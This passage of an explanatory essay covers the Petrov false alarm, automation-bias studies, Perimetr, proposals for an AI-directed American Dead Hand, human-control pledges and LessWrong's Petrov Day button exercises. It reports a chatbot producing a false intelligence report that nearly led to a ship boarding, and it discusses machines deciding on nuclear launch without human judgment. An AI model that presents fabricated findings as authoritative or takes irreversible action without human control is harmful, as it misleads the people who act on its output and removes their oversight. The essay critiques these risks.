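The numbers are small, however. The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean 3, 11 and 4 launches. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise, and nobody faced real consequences. No group had a human adviser, so the participants may have been deferring to a source with a good record rather than to a machine. The experiment also did not test whether people who had learned to distrust an adviser after it failed might ignore a later warning that was true.

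A much larger experiment did compare human and machine advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from judging a missile warning, but the result suggests that the danger depends partly on how much the operator knows about the machine.

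### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN revealed a case from outside the laboratory. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

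Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war".

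That is one person's judgment, and boarding a ship is very different from launching a missile. Still, people were in the loop at every step. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error occurred under direct human supervision. People also caught it, but only after others had acted on it. Unlike the officers at SAC, whoever received the report had no second display that contradicted it.

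Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026) that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

Slovic and Lin (2026) extend this worry to nuclear crises in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They warn that current AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Unlike Petrov, who had too little information to check the warning against, a leader with an AI adviser might have far too much and little time to find the part that mattered.

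### Perimetr and retaliation after the leadership's death

The Soviet Union was meanwhile building a system that appears to be the opposite of Petrov. Perimetr, also called Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for *Wired*, both drew on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on it. In outline, the system worked like this:

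1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. If they found such signs, the system checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If the links were open and no further signs of attack followed, it stood down.
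4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decided to go ahead, they launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew over the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the missiles that had survived.

The military put Perimetr into service in January 1985, about 16 months after Petrov's alarm. Even if it had been running that night, the false alarm would not have set it off.

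Perimetr seems to pose the danger that the Petrov story illustrates. It relied on machines to determine whether a nuclear war had begun, at a moment when nobody could check the result with Moscow. An accidental explosion and a communications failure during a crisis might have met its conditions. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version, which suggests that they shared some of this worry.

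Yarynich saw Perimetr as a restraint. A leader who receives a doubtful warning may feel that he must fire at once or lose the chance. With Perimetr switched on, he could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he died. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no launch. Such a system would have made an error like Oko's less dangerous by removing a reason to act on early warning alone.

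This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on Soviet leaders trusting the system to retaliate, and there is little evidence of how much they did. It also concerns only their own restraint. Assured retaliation is also supposed to discourage an enemy from striking first, but Perimetr could not discourage an American strike because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

The bunker crew kept humans in the loop in Perimetr, but they were a weak safeguard. They would have known that their leaders had given permission, that sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow did not answer. Unlike Petrov, who could call headquarters and then wait to see if anything happened, they would have had nobody to call, and everything they knew would have pointed towards launching. They might have refused to launch, but the design gave them few grounds to.

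### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed something similar for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They suggested that the country might need an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself, using responses decided in advance.

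This went further than Perimetr, which waited for explosions and left the last decision to a crew. Critics reacted quickly. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argued that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused.

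The proposal's weakest point is its account of the problem. American missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president can wait out a doubtful warning without losing the ability to retaliate. A surprise attack might destroy the chain of people who can give the order, but more survivable communications or successors with clear authority would address that without relying on a machine to recognise an attack. Such a machine would also have no real attacks to learn from, a difficulty Scharre raises about AI in this role.

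In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that fires automatically makes the threat more believable because no leader has to decide to carry it out. It is dangerous for the same reason, since no one would question a false alarm before the machine fired.

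### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed state has announced that it will let AI decide on a launch, and several have promised not to. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending that agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make the same pledge individually if a joint statement is too difficult.

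In Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

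These commitments mostly concern the final decision. The 2022 wording is broader, because "informing" could cover early warning and advice, but it does not define which actions are critical or what counts as control. Biden and Xi's agreement mentions only the decision itself. A government could keep to it while AI filtered the sensor data, estimated the probability of an attack, and wrote the summary on the president's screen.

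Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information as the United States modernises them. Better processing might well prevent some false alarms. A system trained to recognise reflected sunlight could have prevented Petrov's. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers have fixated on AI launching weapons and neglected more realistic threats.

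The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The false alarms and the experiments suggest that officers could keep access to raw sensor data alongside any AI assessment, train with systems that sometimes fail, and be allowed to end an alert once they have good reason to think it false. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, people controlled every step, as all of these commitments would require, and they still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft.

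## How is Petrov commemorated, and what is Petrov Day?

The Association of World Citizens gave Petrov an award on 21 May 2004, twenty years after he left the army. It came with a trophy and $1,000, and the association said it was for helping to prevent a catastrophe. The association honoured him again in January 2006 at the United Nations in New York, and the Russian mission responded by stating that no one person could have prevented a nuclear war.

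Larger prizes followed in Germany. In February 2012 Petrov received the German Media Award for 2011 at a ceremony in Baden-Baden. A year later he received the Dresden Peace Prize, worth €25,000, for averting a potential nuclear war. He died on 19 May 2017, aged 77, but the news did not spread until September, after a friend called to wish him a happy birthday.

On 26 September 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, gave Petrov its $50,000 Future of Life Award. His daughter Elena collected it in New York. His son Dmitri missed his flight because the American embassy had delayed his visa. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, said at the ceremony that a nuclear war might have begun by accident if Petrov had not decided wisely, though Podvig doubts that one would have.

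### The film and Petrov's view of himself

Peter Anthony took about ten years to make *The Man Who Saved the World* (2013), a Danish film about Petrov. It combines footage of Petrov's 2006 trip to the United States, where he met the actor Kevin Costner, with acted scenes of the false alarm, in which Sergey Shnyryov plays Petrov. The film won two Danish awards for best documentary, but the Woodstock Film Festival gave it an honourable mention as a narrative feature.

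The film's acted scenes arguably give Petrov a larger role than he claimed for himself. In them, he convinces his superiors that the system has malfunctioned and argues for waiting for radar confirmation before any counter-attack. By his own account, he called headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited to see whether he was right.

In an interview for the film, Petrov said he was simply doing his job and had been "the right person at the right time, that's all". His wife knew nothing about the incident for ten years, and when she asked what he had done, he told her he had done nothing. He also said he did not know whether to regard himself as a hero. His answer to his wife was too modest, since he had contradicted his computer in a report to headquarters, but his description of himself as a man doing his job is closer than the film's title to the historians' accounts.

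### Yudkowsky's post and the candlelit ceremony

Petrov Day began with a short post, first published on the blog Overcoming Bias, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. He later founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and threats to humanity's survival. In *9/26 is Petrov Day*, Yudkowsky (2007) retold the story of the false alarm and asked readers to mark its anniversary: "Wherever you are, whatever you're doing, take a minute to not destroy the world." He hoped that people who decide not to start nuclear wars would one day be as famous as Britney Spears. Two days after the anniversary, Kimer (2007) recommended the post in *Petrov Day*, on a blog about Russian affairs.

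Yudkowsky simplified the history. He wrote that Soviet policy called for launch on warning, which Podvig disputes. He also wrote that Petrov relied solely on the small number of missiles, but a commenter pointed out that Petrov had given other reasons. Other commenters objected that a nuclear war would have killed a vast number of people without literally destroying the world, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

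Some readers also wanted to reward Petrov. The economist Robin Hanson asked how to send him money. Carl Shulman proposed a prize for averting enormous disasters, with Petrov as the first nominee, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom liked the idea. The Future of Life Award later came close to what Shulman had described, but the first award, in 2017, went to the family of Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who reportedly refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

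In 2014 James Babcock wrote a booklet that turned the anniversary into a ceremony. The ceremony is meant to make participants feel the danger of human extinction, not only understand it. Secular Solstice's *Petrov Day* gives the intended size as five to ten people. Babcock deliberately made the ceremony hard to enlarge by requiring everyone to sit within reach of the candles.

LessWrong's *Petrov Day* contains an illustrated version of the ceremony. Participants sit in a darkened room and take turns reading aloud from a history of human progress that includes passages from Malthus, Galileo and Oppenheimer. They light six candles, for fire, language, writing, science, industry and computers. When the story reaches the Black Death, the reader blows out the candle for science and relights it from the other three lit candles, to show that knowledge survives when people keep copies of it. Each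 person also writes down the name of their oldest known relative and something surprising they learned in the past week, and the group piles up the papers.

When the Petrov Day ceremony reaches the Cuban missile crisis, a participant holds the candle representing industry over a pile of papers while the others hear how close a submarine came to firing. The group repeats this for Petrov, holding the flame so close that a twitch could set the papers alight. The reader asks what the others would have done, and everyone holds their breath. Then they hear Petrov's reasons for doubting the computer, and the candle goes back to its place. At the end, two unlit candles represent good and bad futures.

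The readings include Petrov's remark that he had written the operations procedure for such alarms himself. If he did, he knew better than most officers what it could not cover.

The booklet has errors of its own. After LessWrong published the illustrated version in 2025, a commenter wrote that its account of Arkhipov was wrong and that it misnamed the Dresden prize. One of the people behind the ceremony promised to make the corrections.

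### The button on LessWrong

By 2016 some groups had added a red button to the ceremony. Arnold (2016) describes two versions in *Petrov Day*. A group playing alone could press the button to end its own party. When groups in two cities played together, one could end the other's party, but only after a two-minute countdown that gave the other group time to retaliate.

For Petrov Day in 2019, the LessWrong team put a button on the site's front page. Anyone could press it, but only someone with a valid launch code could take the page down for 24 hours. Ben Pace, a member of the team, sent codes to 125 users he trusted. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some by accident or to find out what it did. Eighteen entered codes, but none of them had received a real one, so the page stayed up. One of the trusted users posted fake codes on Facebook,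 and two people tried to use them. Another found the email in a spam folder after the day had ended, so at least one person didn't know they could have taken the page down.

In 2020, Pace more than doubled the number of recipients, to 270 users. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) reproduces the email he sent them, which included personal codes so that everyone would know who had taken the page down. He estimated a 20% risk that someone would take it down, compared with 40% in 2019.

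One recipient, Chris Leong, asked on Facebook whether he should use his code. Someone who saw the post then messaged him on LessWrong from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". The sender told him that he was one of 30 users chosen for a second part of the experiment, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his about seven minutes later, and the front page went down for the rest of the day.

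Several users noticed that the trick, which the organisers had not planned, had made the exercise more like the events of 1983. In 2019 recipients had no reason to enter a code unless they wanted to cause trouble, whereas Leong received a false warning with a deadline and had to decide whether to believe it. He had reason to doubt it, because Pace had sent the original instructions under his own name, both by email and on the site, while the new message came only through the site and from an unfamiliar account. This was the only year in which the button tested whether people could recognise a false warning.

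Leong said he had thought of it as just a game. Oliver Habryka, who also worked on the site, replied that he was disappointed and that he cared about people being able to coordinate to keep the site up. Pace concluded that good intentions were not enough, and that anyone who holds such power also has to be hard to trick.

In 2021 LessWrong marked Petrov Day jointly with the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. A hundred users of each site received codes that could take down the other's home page for a day, and nobody used one. *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), by an organiser called Ruby, reports that 70 recipients on the Effective Altruism Forum and 30 on LessWrong opened the email. The tracking may have missed some who opened it, but the result is weak evidence of restraint if half the recipients did not know they could take down a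 page.

### The dispute over what the button teaches

Ruby thought that Petrov Day should honour people who avoid destroying the world and who use their own judgment despite pressure from others. Ruby also wanted it to encourage cooperation and discourage people from taking large, irreversible actions alone. These aims can conflict, because Petrov acted alone. Ruby answered that people should trust their own judgment when deciding to hold back from something destructive, but should not do something destructive on that judgment alone.

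The organisers also hoped to build trust. Ruby wanted to be able to say truthfully that the site had given a thousand people the chance to do damage and none had taken it. Members of the community might one day face real decisions about AI or biotechnology, and Ruby thought they should practise their values before then.

Many critics replied that the exercise reversed Petrov's situation. One commenter on *Petrov Day Retrospective* wrote that Petrov defied social pressure and risked his career, while LessWrong users faced pressure to leave the button alone and public shame if they pressed it. By obeying, the commenter argued, they showed that they would "fall in line and do what they are told". Another wrote that almost everyone who has been able to start a nuclear war has refrained, including Stalin and Mao. This commenter thought Petrov was special because he reasoned well under real uncertainty,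 with severe consequences for not reporting the apparent attack.

Ruby answered that the most important thing about Petrov was still that he did not press the metaphorical button, and that the day could honour others who kept a crisis from escalating. Another participant thought a community with strong norms might produce people who resist bad orders elsewhere, as religious communities have produced many conscientious objectors.

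The critics are right that the button was a poor model of Petrov's decision. Ruby admitted that judgment against pressure is hard to represent in a game. The argument that the exercise builds trust is also weaker than it looks, because people who fear being named behave the same way as people who are committed to restraint. One recipient on the Effective Altruism Forum found it extremely easy not to press, given the incentives, and so did not feel that it had shown anything about trustworthiness. A defender replied that the achievement was finding a hundred people who would not press the button for fun, but that mostly tests how well the organisers choose people.

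Jeffrey Ladish tried to create a real temptation to attack, which the LessWrong button lacked. On Petrov Day in 2021 he told members of a Facebook group that they could "nuke" either the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, or the Against Malaria Foundation. If nobody attacked, he would give each organisation $100. If only one was hit, the other would get $300, and if both were hit, neither would get anything. Someone attacked the institute, nobody retaliated, and the malaria charity received $300. The attack raised the total donation from $200 to $300, so a well-meaning person could have had a reason to strike, though one trial is weak evidence of how often people would.

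Participants also disagreed about how much was at stake. Ruby estimated that running LessWrong would cost about $1 million a year at market salaries, or $2,700 a day, and that the site was worth at least that much to its users. A critic valued the site at $10 million a year but estimated the loss at only about $300. The critic divided the daily figure by ten because people can easily manage without the site for one day, and by ten again because only the front page went down. An organiser accepted that the rest of the site kept working, but thought a good ritual should create $10,000 of value to justify the time spent on it.

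A more serious complaint was that nobody had asked the recipients whether they wanted codes. People who objected to the exercise had no good way to show it, because doing nothing looked like cooperation and pressing the button could damage their reputation and even their job prospects. Ruby accepted this criticism and apologised for an invitation that newcomers could have mistaken for one to a murder-mystery game. Ruby also admitted not rereading the previous year's comments, which had raised many of the same problems. In *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), the organiser on the Effective Altruism Forum apologised to anyone the activity had stressed.

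### Later formats

LessWrong held another exercise in 2022, but in 2023 the team made the disagreement itself the subject. According to Arnold (2024), in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*, many users received a message asking them to choose the most important virtue of Petrov Day: avoiding actions that endanger civilisation, reporting honestly what one believes, adapting quickly to new situations, or resisting social pressure. A second message told people that their choice was in the minority, but that they could impose it on the next year's celebration by clicking a link, which someone did. Unlike the plain button, the link let people promote something they valued by overriding everyone else.

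The 2024 exercise was an elaborate game for about 300 people who had opted in, which addressed the complaint about consent. Some players were generals leading two fictional sides, EastWrong and WestWrong, and others played civilians. The generals found ways to trust each other, and the fictional world survived. One player suggested adding more obstacles to trust next time.

In 2025 the team replaced the button with the illustrated ceremony. *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* gives two main reasons: the 2024 game would have been hard to top, and some users had never known whether they were in a game or a sacred ritual in which others would judge them. The team also encouraged people to hold their own gatherings, with little apparent success. One reader, who was teaching a course on AI safety that day, divided the students into two teams that could destroy each other and sent them false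 alarms. One team fired, and the other was eliminated without responding.

People continue to adapt the candlelit ceremony. A group in Austin, Texas, wrote its own version, *Petrov Day Ceremony*, with eight candles. In September 2026 a LessWrong user preparing to celebrate the day for the first time combined parts of four existing booklets. *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) lists the changes, including a separate candle for agriculture and a mention of the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The user also removed the claim that the Black Death had held back science, and cut most of the AI readings so that friends uninterested in AI risk could enjoy the evening.
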